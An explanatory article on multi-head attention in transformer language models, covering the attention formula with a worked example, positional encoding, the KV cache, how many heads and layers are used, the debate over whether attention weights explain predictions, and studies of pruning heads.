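# Multi-head attention and stacked attention layers in large language models: what the repeated look-up does for each token

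## One look-up: how an attention head updates a token (2014 to 2017)

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Attention moves information between these vectors. For a given token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the token's own vector. A unit that does this is called an attention head. Each layer of the model runs many heads side by side, and the model has many layers, so it revises every token's vector many times before it predicts the next token. Most current language models follow the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017.

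### Why a token needs its context

The model takes a token's first vector from a table with one row for each entry in its vocabulary, so a given word starts with the same vector in every sentence. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a second version that ends in "wide" instead of "tired". "It" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but its starting vector is the same in both. The model also processes tokens from left to right, so neither "tired" nor "wide" has appeared when it reaches "it". A useful vector for "it" at that point should therefore draw on both "chicken" and "road".

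These vectors had 512 numbers in the standard version of the 2017 model and have 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer changes them in two steps, an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). The MLP processes each token's vector separately. In the 2017 design, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to 512. Each layer has its own pair of matrices and applies the same pair at every position. Both parts of the layer add their output to the token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Because the MLP doesn't combine information from different tokens, information about the chicken can reach "it" only through attention.

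After the last layer, one more matrix converts the latest token's vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. These are the model's probabilities for the next token. Training compares them with the token that actually came next and adjusts all the matrices a little to make that token more probable. If a head connects pronouns with nouns, it does so because of this training, not because someone programmed it to.

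### From translation to the transformer

Attention was introduced to improve machine translation. Neural translators of the early 2010s typically used two recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The first network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and the second, the decoder, wrote the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that the single vector was a bottleneck. Their English-to-French system kept one vector for each source word. Before producing each French word, it used a small neural network to score every English word against the decoder's current state. Softmax turned the scores into weights, and the decoder received the weighted sum of the English vectors.

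The results fitted the conjecture. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, the new system scored 26.75 and the older design 17.82 when both had trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the new system still scored 21.50. The older design's scores fell sharply as test sentences grew longer, while those of the 50-word version of the new system did not. A conventional phrase-based system still did better, scoring 33.30 on the same test, and the new system was about level with it only on sentences without rare words.

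That system still read its text word by word. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks. In their transformer, attention also runs within a single text, comparing each token with other tokens of the same text, so information can pass between two distant words in one step. Training became faster because the model could process all positions of a text at once. The transformer also replaced the small scoring network with a dot product, which computers can calculate quickly as part of a large matrix multiplication. It computes separate vectors for scoring a token and for passing on its content, while Bahdanau and colleagues used the same vector for both. The larger version of the transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, over 2 points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight processors.

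The 2017 model was also built for translation, with an encoder and a decoder. Language models keep roughly the decoder half, in which a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The head described below belongs to such a model.

### One head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$ as it enters the attention part of a layer, with $d$ numbers in it. Most current models first normalise this vector, shifting and rescaling its numbers so that they stay in a range where training works well; the equations below take $x_i$ to be the normalised version. The head has four matrices, all set by training. It uses the first three to compute a query, a key and a value for every token:

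$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The head matches the query $q_i$ against other tokens' keys to find information for token $i$. When another token's query matches the key $k_i$, the head passes the value $v_i$ to that token. Queries, keys and values are all much shorter than the token's vector. In the 2017 model, they had 64 numbers each and the token's vector had 512, so a single head works with only a small part of the information in that vector.

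To decide how much token $i$ should take from token $j$, the head computes a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so two unlike tokens can have a high score. For example, a pronoun's query can match the keys of nouns.

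$d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, the head dimension. Vaswani and colleagues explain why they divide by its square root as follows. Suppose the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product is a sum of $d_k$ products of entries, so it has mean 0 and variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, a typical dot product is about 8 in size, and larger heads would produce larger ones. Softmax turns large gaps between scores into weights very close to 0 or 1, where a small change in a matrix hardly changes the output, so training gets little signal about how to adjust it. They suspect that this is why unscaled dot products do worse in large heads. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the typical size back to 1, and the scaling has remained in use.

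Next comes the causal mask. During training the model predicts the next token at every position of a text simultaneously, and the later tokens are already in memory. A head that could read token $i+1$ while the model was predicting it would simply copy the answer. The model therefore sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ is later than $i$. Softmax then converts the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

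Here $m$ runs over token $i$ and all the tokens before it. Masked positions get a weight of zero, since $e$ raised to minus infinity is zero. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are the head's attention pattern and sum to one for each token $i$.

Finally the head mixes the values with these weights and applies its fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, which restores the full width $d$:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

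The layer adds this output to the residual stream of token $i$. Several heads do the same in parallel, each with its own matrices. In practice the model handles all tokens together, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The whole look-up up to the output projection is then one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

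$K^{\top}$ is $K$ with its rows turned into columns, so $QK^{\top}$ holds every query-key dot product. $M$ is the mask, a matrix with minus infinity at the forbidden positions and zero elsewhere. Softmax works on each row separately.

### A worked example

We shorten the chicken sentence to three tokens, "chicken", "road" and "it", and use a head with dimension 4. We set the query of "it" to (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys and values below are invented.

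| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0, 0, 2) |
| road | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1, 0, 2) |
| it | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0, 1, 2) |

The weights come from $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, each divided by their total of 11.11. Without the division by 2, the scores 4, 2 and 0 would have given weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with much more of the weight on the highest score.

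Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives (0.67, 0.24, 0.09, 2.00). For simplicity, suppose that the vector for "it" is (0.50, 0.50, 1.00, −1.00) and that the output projection leaves this mixture unchanged. The mixture is added to the old vector rather than replacing it, so the updated vector for "it" is (1.17, 0.74, 1.09, 1.00). It now contains a lot of "chicken" and some of "road", which is about what a reader would have in mind at that point in the sentence.

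If the training text continues with "was", that token also has a key and a value, but the mask excludes "was", so the weights for "it" stay the same.

### Where the comparison with a look-up fails

The match in an attention head is graded, unlike a dictionary look-up, where a key either matches or does not. Every visible token receives some weight, because $e$ raised to a finite power is never zero. This makes the operation trainable, because a slight change in $W_Q$ or $W_K$ shifts the weights slightly, and training can use the effect on the prediction to adjust both matrices. Graded weights can also help with language. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of translating "the man" as "l'homme", where the right French article depends on the noun after it. Pairing "the" only with "l'" would miss the noun, but their model's graded weights took in both English words.

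The head returns a blend, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09, 2.00), which is not the value of any token in the example. A later layer generally cannot recover from a blend alone which tokens went into it. Vaswani and colleagues described this loss of resolution from averaging as a drawback of their design, and gave each layer several heads partly to offset it. A head can still come close to an exact look-up if training makes the gaps between scores wide enough. With scaled scores of 10, 0 and 0, the first token would receive more than 0.9999 of the weight.

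The weights must sum to one, and softmax responds only to differences between scores. If all three keys match the query equally, each token therefore gets a third of the weight, whether the matches are good or bad. In the example, every value has a 2 as its fourth entry, so the mixture also has a 2 there, whatever the weights are. A head can't set all its weights to zero when no token is relevant. It can contribute little only if the values it mixes are small or cancel out, or if the output projection discards them. This had looked like an advantage in translation, since older alignment methods needed an artificial "nowhere" to which they could assign words without a counterpart. Researchers later found heads in language models that used a substitute for this "nowhere", placing much of their weight on an uninformative position called the attention sink.

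### Position, and the stored keys and values

The score so far does not depend on a token's position. If "chicken" and "road" swapped places in the worked example but kept their keys and values, the mixture for "it" would be identical. To represent word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. The position vectors were built from sine and cosine waves with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens. They chose waves because a fixed step along the text corresponds to a fixed linear operation on the position vector, which they hoped would make relative distance easy for the model to learn. Position vectors learned in training worked about equally well.

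Modern models typically put position into the look-up itself, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods. The usual technique, rotary position embedding, takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two rotated pairs depends on the difference between their angles. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains that position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens, and that the rotation leaves the lengths of the vectors unchanged. For example, the same query and key, five tokens apart, get the same score on the first page of a document as on the last. The technique doesn't rotate the values, so distance affects which tokens a head attends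 to but not directly what it copies from them.

The causal mask lets the model reuse earlier work when it generates text. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These never change, because no earlier token draws on a later one, so the model keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. For each new token, every head computes one query, one key and one value, compares the query with the stored keys, and mixes the stored values. The query is not needed again, so it isn't stored. At the sizes used in 2017, the cache holds 128 numbers per token for every head, and it grows with each token. The total number of comparisons grows faster, because each token is compared with every earlier one. A text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

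### Ablation and activation patching

The formula determines what a head can compute, but experiments are needed to find out what a trained head contributes to a particular prediction. Much of the later evidence comes from two interventions. One is ablation, in which researchers replace the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measure how much worse the model performs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified, since zero has no special meaning inside a model.

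Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt. For example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the head's output, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the head's own, and see whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift reflects information about the landmark, whereas an ablation would also disturb anything else the head carries. Inserting an output from a working prompt into a spoiled one tests whether that output is enough to restore the behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour needs it. Patching one head at a time cannot, in general, show whether the measured effect would stay the same if another head changed too, a limitation that *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan,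 2026) analyses mathematically.

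## Many look-ups per layer, many layers per token (2017 to 2020)

### Why a layer has several heads

A single head has only one set of weights for each token. If "it" needs information from both "chicken" and "road", the head has to divide its weight between them, and the weight on "chicken" scales every entry of that token's value. With two heads, one can put nearly all its weight on "chicken" and the other on "road". *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization* (2018) illustrates this with "Bush", from which one head attends to "talk" and another to "Sharon".

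Vaswani and colleagues used several heads partly to offset the effect of averaging. They wrote that multiple heads let the model attend to "information from different representation subspaces at different positions". A subspace here is the part of a token's vector that a head's matrices pick out. The claim about positions follows from the softmax, but the claim about subspaces is less certain. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019) describes a test on transformers trained to solve maths problems. The researchers used a simple linear map to recover nearly all the information in a token's full vector from the value that a single head had computed from it. This suggests that, at least in those models, a head's value was not a narrow selection from the vector.

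Several heads need not have more parameters than one. The 2017 model has eight heads, each with 64 numbers per query, key and value, where a single head would have 512. The eight small query matrices together have as many entries as the single head's large one, and the same is true of the key and value matrices.

### How many heads work best

Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while keeping computation constant. They scored English-to-German translation on a development set using BLEU and perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct next word piece a higher probability.

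| Heads per layer | Numbers per query, key and value | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.8 | 4.92 |
| 16 | 32 | 25.8 | 4.91 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 | 5.01 |

Going from one head to four brought most of the gain, and the one-head version was only 0.9 BLEU below the best. Results got worse with 32 heads, probably because each head was too small. In a separate test, Vaswani and colleagues kept eight heads and shortened only the queries and keys, from 64 numbers to 16. BLEU fell from 25.8 to 25.1, although this also made the model slightly smaller.

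Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head can produce any attention pattern with positive weights, given suitable query and key matrices, if its dimension is at least the number of tokens and no token's vector is a weighted sum of the others. With a smaller dimension, there are patterns that no choice of matrices can produce. They also trained versions of BERT-large, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words, with different numbers of heads but the same number of parameters. Going from 8 heads to 32 lowered the F1 score on a question-answering test only slightly, from 90.89 to 90.45. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a model can work well with smaller heads. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did so with heads of dimension 128 for texts of up to 2,048 tokens (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language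 Models are Few-Shot Learners*), although the theorem would require a dimension of 2,048 for the longest of these texts.

Later theoretical papers showed that heads can be too small or too few. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, constructed a function that one full-size head can compute for a text of any length. Small heads cannot approximate it unless their number grows exponentially with the width of the token's vector, though extra layers help for short texts. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, studied models with too few heads. In one of their examples, the task is to add the largest and smallest numbers in a list. Two heads can find one number each, but a single small head has to fit both into the same short vector. They proved that in one-layer models with heads of fixed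 size, the number of parameters needed can grow exponentially with the length of the input when there are fewer heads than separate facts to find.

Yu and colleagues then trained one-layer models on a task with four separate maxima. The error dropped sharply when the models had four heads, and it no longer rose as the list got longer. For deeper models, they conjecture that the number of layers times the number of heads must at least equal the number of facts.

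Yu and colleagues describe the usual choices of 32, 64 or 128 heads as largely heuristic. The best head size can change with model size. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), which tests an alternative to softmax attention, reports that heads of dimension 64 did worse than smaller ones in small models. The main models still used dimension 64, because the gap shrank as models grew and fewer heads ran faster.

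### Joining the outputs and adding them

The previous section gave each head its own output projection and added the results to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues instead describe the layer as joining the mixtures from all its heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two descriptions are equivalent.

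Let $r_i^1, \dots, r_i^H$ be the value mixtures that the $H$ heads of a layer compute for token $i$. The large matrix $W_O$ has one row for each entry of the joined vector. Cut it into $H$ blocks of rows, so that block $W_O^1$ has the rows that multiply the entries from head 1, and so on. Then

$$[\,r_i^1,\; r_i^2,\; \dots,\; r_i^H\,]\;W_O \;=\; r_i^1 W_O^1 + r_i^2 W_O^2 + \dots + r_i^H W_O^H$$

For example, take two heads with mixtures (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let the first column of $W_O$ be (2, 1, 1, −1). The first entry of the layer's output is 1·2 + 2·1 + 3·1 + 1·(−1) = 6. Head 1 contributes the first two products, which add up to 4, and head 2 contributes the last two, which add up to 2. The other columns work the same way. Software uses the joined form because computers handle one large multiplication more efficiently than many small ones.

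The large output matrix therefore doesn't let the heads influence one another. Head 1 contributes 4 to that entry regardless of what head 2 outputs. All the heads in a layer also read the same vectors, before any head has added its output, so none can use another's output. The MLP in the same layer is the first part of the model that can use the heads' outputs, followed by the heads in later layers. Researchers call it composition when a head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

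Some variants connect the heads within a layer. *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) adds small trained matrices that mix the scores of different heads before the softmax and their weights after it, which improved predictions of missing words. *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) also connects the heads. However, in experiments described in *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026), models with talking heads learned almost no interaction when training adjusted the matrices in small steps, and ended up behaving like standard models.

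### Heads side by side or in a stack

A model could also give each head its own layer, so that it could use the results of all earlier heads. In principle this loses nothing, since $h$ one-head layers in sequence can reproduce a layer with $h$ heads, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) explains. In *Multi-head or Single-head?*, Liu, Liu and Han (2021) rebuilt BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, as 384 layers of one head. They made each MLP 16 times narrower, so the total size stayed about the same.

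The stacked version did better, with 87.7% accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 86.3% for the original. In translation, 48 layers of one head scored 28.40 BLEU and six layers of eight heads scored 27.90. But Liu and colleagues had to use a special method for setting the initial matrices before two of their three stacked models would train properly, and the stacked translation model trained at about half the speed. They concluded that the main benefit of having many heads in a layer is more stable training. On this evidence, a layer of parallel heads is partly a practical compromise, because it fits many look-ups into a network shallow enough to train easily.

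The 2017 experiments also suggest that depth matters. When Vaswani and colleagues cut their model from six layers to two, BLEU fell from 25.8 to 23.7, a larger loss than from cutting eight heads to one. The comparison is uneven because the two-layer model had 36 million parameters instead of 65 million. With eight layers, BLEU was 25.5, slightly lower than with six, although perplexity improved a little.

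### One token through two layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps of a layer for models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. If $z_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, the layer computes

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(z_l)), \qquad \hat{z}_l = z_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{z}_l)), \qquad z_{l+1} = \hat{z}_l + m_l$$

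Here $a_l$ is the sum of the outputs of all the heads, and Norm is the rescaling that precedes each part.

In the text "The old chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for the last token, "it", enters layer 1 straight from the vocabulary table. All the heads read this vector and add their outputs to it, and then the MLP reads the updated vector and adds its own output. Layer 2 repeats these steps with new matrices. Its heads work from the vectors that layer 1 produced, computing their queries from the one for "it" and their keys and values from those for the other tokens.

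Those other vectors have changed as well. Suppose the first entry of each vector stands for "chicken" and the second for "old", so that the token "chicken" starts as (1, 0) and "old" as (0, 1). This example leaves out the MLP and the rescaling, and each head copies vectors unchanged. In layer 1, a head at "chicken" puts a weight of 0.8 on "old" and 0.2 on "chicken". Its output, (0.2, 0.8), is added to the vector for "chicken", which becomes (1.2, 0.8). In layer 2, a head at "it" puts a weight of 0.9 on "chicken" and receives 0.9 × (1.2, 0.8) = (1.08, 0.72) from that position. The vector for "it" now contains the information that the chicken is old, even if no head at "it" attended to "old".

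A head in layer 20 reads vectors to which 19 layers have already added information in this way. When it attends to a word, it reads whatever the model has gathered at that word's position. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the residual stream's space is often dedicated to information about other tokens. A large weight on "chicken" in layer 20 is therefore weak evidence that the head is copying the word "chicken".

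The vector at "chicken" can only contain information from "The old chicken", because the causal mask excludes everything after it. A head in layer 20 reads the vectors as they enter layer 20, so it can't use anything that later layers compute at those positions. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of the layers had little effect on later tokens, which suggests that the first half gathers most of the useful information.

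### Counting the look-ups

The number of head operations per token is the number of layers times the number of query heads in each layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so it performs 96 × 96 = 9,216 head operations per token. The smallest model Brown and colleagues trained alongside it has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it performs 144.

Larger models don't necessarily perform more head operations per token. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but with 61 layers of 64 heads, it performs fewer head operations, 3,904 per token. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers chose 64 heads partly to reduce the computing resources attention uses when the model generates text.

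The rule uses the number of query heads because in some models several heads share their keys and values. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a 16-layer test model with 32 query heads per layer but only 4 sets of keys and values. Each query head still has its own attention pattern, so the count is 16 × 32 = 512. This model also does not follow the 2017 practice of dividing the token's vector among the heads. Each head's query has 128 numbers, so the 32 queries in a layer have 4,096 in total, twice the 2,048 in the token's vector.

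GPT-3 performs 9,216 head operations for each token, but the number of comparisons in each operation depends on the token's position in the text. A head operation compares the tenth token's query with 10 keys and the 2,048th token's query with 2,048 keys. If all layers used full attention, the total would rise from 92,160 comparisons for the tenth token to about 18.9 million for the 2,048th. The actual number is lower because GPT-3 alternates full-attention layers with layers in which each token can attend only to a band of nearby tokens.

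*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) gives a formula for the arithmetic operations needed to generate one token:

$$2P + 2LTd_q$$

$P$ is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables, $L$ the number of layers, $T$ the number of stored tokens, and $d_q$ the combined length of a layer's queries. The first term counts the operations needed to multiply by the model's matrices, and it stays the same regardless of text length. The second counts those needed to compare queries with stored keys. For GPT-3, the first term is about 350 billion operations. With 2,048 stored tokens and full attention in every layer, the second would be about 4.8 billion, or just over 1% of the first. Mixing the values would take about another 4.8 billion. For a model of this shape, the comparisons alone would require as many operations as all the matrix multiplications once about 148,000 tokens were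 stored.

### What the model computes once and what it repeats

The model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, one layer at a time. Each token goes through the stack only once, because the KV cache stores its keys and values from every layer.

To continue the text, the model sends only the newest token through the stack, which produces 9,216 new queries in a model of GPT-3's size. The model compares these queries with the stored keys, and repeats the comparison for each new token. In a text of 1,200 tokens with full attention, every token goes through the layers once, but each head uses the first token's key 1,200 times and the last token's key once. At GPT-3's sizes, the stored keys and values come to about 2.4 million numbers per token, or 4.8 billion for a text of 2,048 tokens.

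The model converts the last layer's output into logits, chooses a token, and starts again in layer 1 with that token's vector from the vocabulary table. The new token can use the keys and values that every layer has stored for earlier positions. The last layer's output is not stored with them, so it affects the new token only through the choice of token.

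## First studies of what heads do, and how many are needed (2018 to 2020)

In 2018 and 2019, researchers investigated what each attention head does and whether a model needs all its heads, mostly by studying BERT and translation models. BERT and the encoder of a translation model have no causal mask, so a token can attend to words on both sides of it.

### Heads that follow grammatical relations

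Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined a version of BERT with 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. For every word, they took the other word to which a head gave the most weight, and used grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles to check whether the two stood in a particular grammatical relation. The test involved no further training, so a head could score well only if it already picked out the relation or happened to favor words at the right distance. Related words often stand a typical distance apart. For example, "the" usually comes just before its noun. As a baseline, they therefore used a rule that always picks the word at the distance that works best for the relation.

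| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article to its noun | "the" → "road" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | "road" → "cross" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | "on" → "road" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | "chicken" → "cross" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Modifying noun to main noun | "chicken" → "farm" | 70.4% | 70.2% |

The first three heads clearly respond to more than distance, while the last does no better than the rule. No single head handled grammar in general. Across all relations, the best head was right for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. A small classifier that combined the weights of all the heads with information about the words reached 77%, so the heads together held much more grammatical information than any single head did.

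Another head linked expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "it" and "chicken". It matched them to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, close to the 69% achieved by a system of hand-written rules. Other patterns had little to do with grammar. Four heads put over half their weight on the previous token, and five did the same with the next token. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to a token that only marks the end of a passage and served as an attention sink.

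In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues found similar roles in models that translate English into Russian, German and French. Each encoder had 48 heads. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a fixed-distance rule. In every model, one head in the first layer gave extra weight to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head gave the most weight to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

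The training text affected how well the heads tracked grammar. The best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time in the model trained on subtitles, but 45% in a model trained on more formal text. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because subtitles use "I" and "you" far more often, which makes the subject more important for choosing the verb form.

### Whether an attention pattern explains a prediction

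By this time, many papers were presenting attention weights as explanations. They often coloured the words of a film review by weight, and a reader would conclude that the darkest words had made the model call the review negative. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption on models simpler than a transformer. In these models, a recurrent network processed the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer then combined these vectors into one, which the model used to make its prediction.

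They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in the word's input, and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the first measure averaged about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processed each word separately.

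Next they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Diabetes diagnosis was an exception. A few words in a patient's record are enough to decide the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

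In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set individual attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but for one type of model it left the decision unchanged in roughly 86% to 91% of texts, even though that model was usually weighing ten sentences or fewer. They then removed items in order until the decision changed. Ranking items by how sensitive the decision was to each weight often took fewer removals than ranking them by the weights themselves. Attention weights were a much better guide to importance in models without a recurrent network. Serrano and Smith attribute this to the recurrent network spreading information from a few telling words across the vectors of many others, so that removing one vector loses little.

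Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text without showing that any one trained model would produce them. Jain and Wallace's success was unsurprising, since they had over a hundred weights to adjust and only a single yes-or-no output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second set of weights does not make the first a false explanation.

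They ran four tests of their own:

- Giving every word equal weight hardly hurt performance on two news datasets. On one of them the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention wasn't needed for these tasks, so they could not settle the dispute.
- Eight training runs that differed only in their random starting point showed how much weights vary anyway. For negative diabetes cases they varied a great deal, which made Jain and Wallace's substitutes look less remarkable.
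- They trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. This worked, although the weights could not move as far as when Jain and Wallace altered them text by text.
- They fixed the weights inside a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the imitators' weights 0.700. The original weights had therefore captured something about which words are useful. On one medical dataset, however, the imitators' weights did just as well.

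Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded from their results that anyone looking to attention weights for the one true explanation of a model's decision should be cautious. Both sides had shown that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. They still disagreed, mainly about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible.

None of these experiments used a transformer, but the equations of an attention head suggest similar limits. Token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j W_O$ to the head's output, and the attention pattern shows only $\alpha_{ij}$. If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a token whose value has length 0.1 after the output projection, and a weight of 0.2 on another whose projected value has length 5, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 1. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction for this among the follow-ups to the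 dispute. Even with the correction, it is unclear whether any later part of the model used the value, or what the value contained, since its contents may have come from other tokens in earlier layers. An attention pattern shows where a head could have taken information from, so researchers turned to ablation to find out whether that information mattered.

### Removing heads

Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each encoder head by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for each open gate. The gates ended up almost fully open or fully closed. The model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 of its 48 encoder heads removed on a standard English-to-Russian dataset, and 0.25 BLEU with 44 removed on subtitles. Heads with recognisable roles were generally removed last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had every role the team had identified.

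These figures show how many heads a model can work with after further training, which may be fewer than it used before. The encoder kept training as heads were removed, and some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. In a large English-to-French model, they set the output of each of the 96 encoder heads to zero, one head at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. They then reduced one layer at a time to its best head. In BERT, this caused no significant loss on MNLI, a sentence-pair test, whichever layer was reduced. Most layers of the translation model also worked with one head. Reducing the last layer that connects the decoder to the encoder lowered BLEU by 13.56, but the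 largest loss from any other layer was 1.31. Language models have no such connecting layers.

Removing heads throughout the model did more damage. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly the model's error responded to a small change in each head's output, then removed the lowest-ranked first. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance fell noticeably, and beyond that it dropped sharply. So although 88 of the 96 encoder heads had seemed dispensable when removed one at a time, the model performed badly when most of its heads were removed together.

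A model that can lose heads after training may still have needed them during training. Voita and colleagues pruned their translation model from 144 heads to 26, across all three kinds of attention, and its BLEU score fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41. Michel and colleagues tracked a smaller model during training and found that its heads were about equally important in the first two passes through the data. By the tenth pass, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep at least 85% of its score.

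### Why a head with a clear role can seem unnecessary

One reason is that some heads duplicate each other. Voita and colleagues found several heads that tracked the same grammatical relation. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one. Tests that remove one head at a time will then make both look unimportant. Later studies also found backup heads, which contribute more once another head is removed.

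A head may also be needed only occasionally. Clark and colleagues' direct-object head put most of its weight on the end-of-passage token when the current word was not a noun. If a head's function matters for only a small share of tokens, removing the head may barely change an average score. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a related explanation for redundancy in newer models, which is that some heads attend mostly to the first token, an attention sink.

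Sometimes the test doesn't measure what the head does. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles improved by 0.92, but the number of memorised passages the model could reproduce word for word fell by 91.5%. Chowdhury had used the same Wikipedia benchmark to choose which heads to remove, so the heads were redundant only by that measure.

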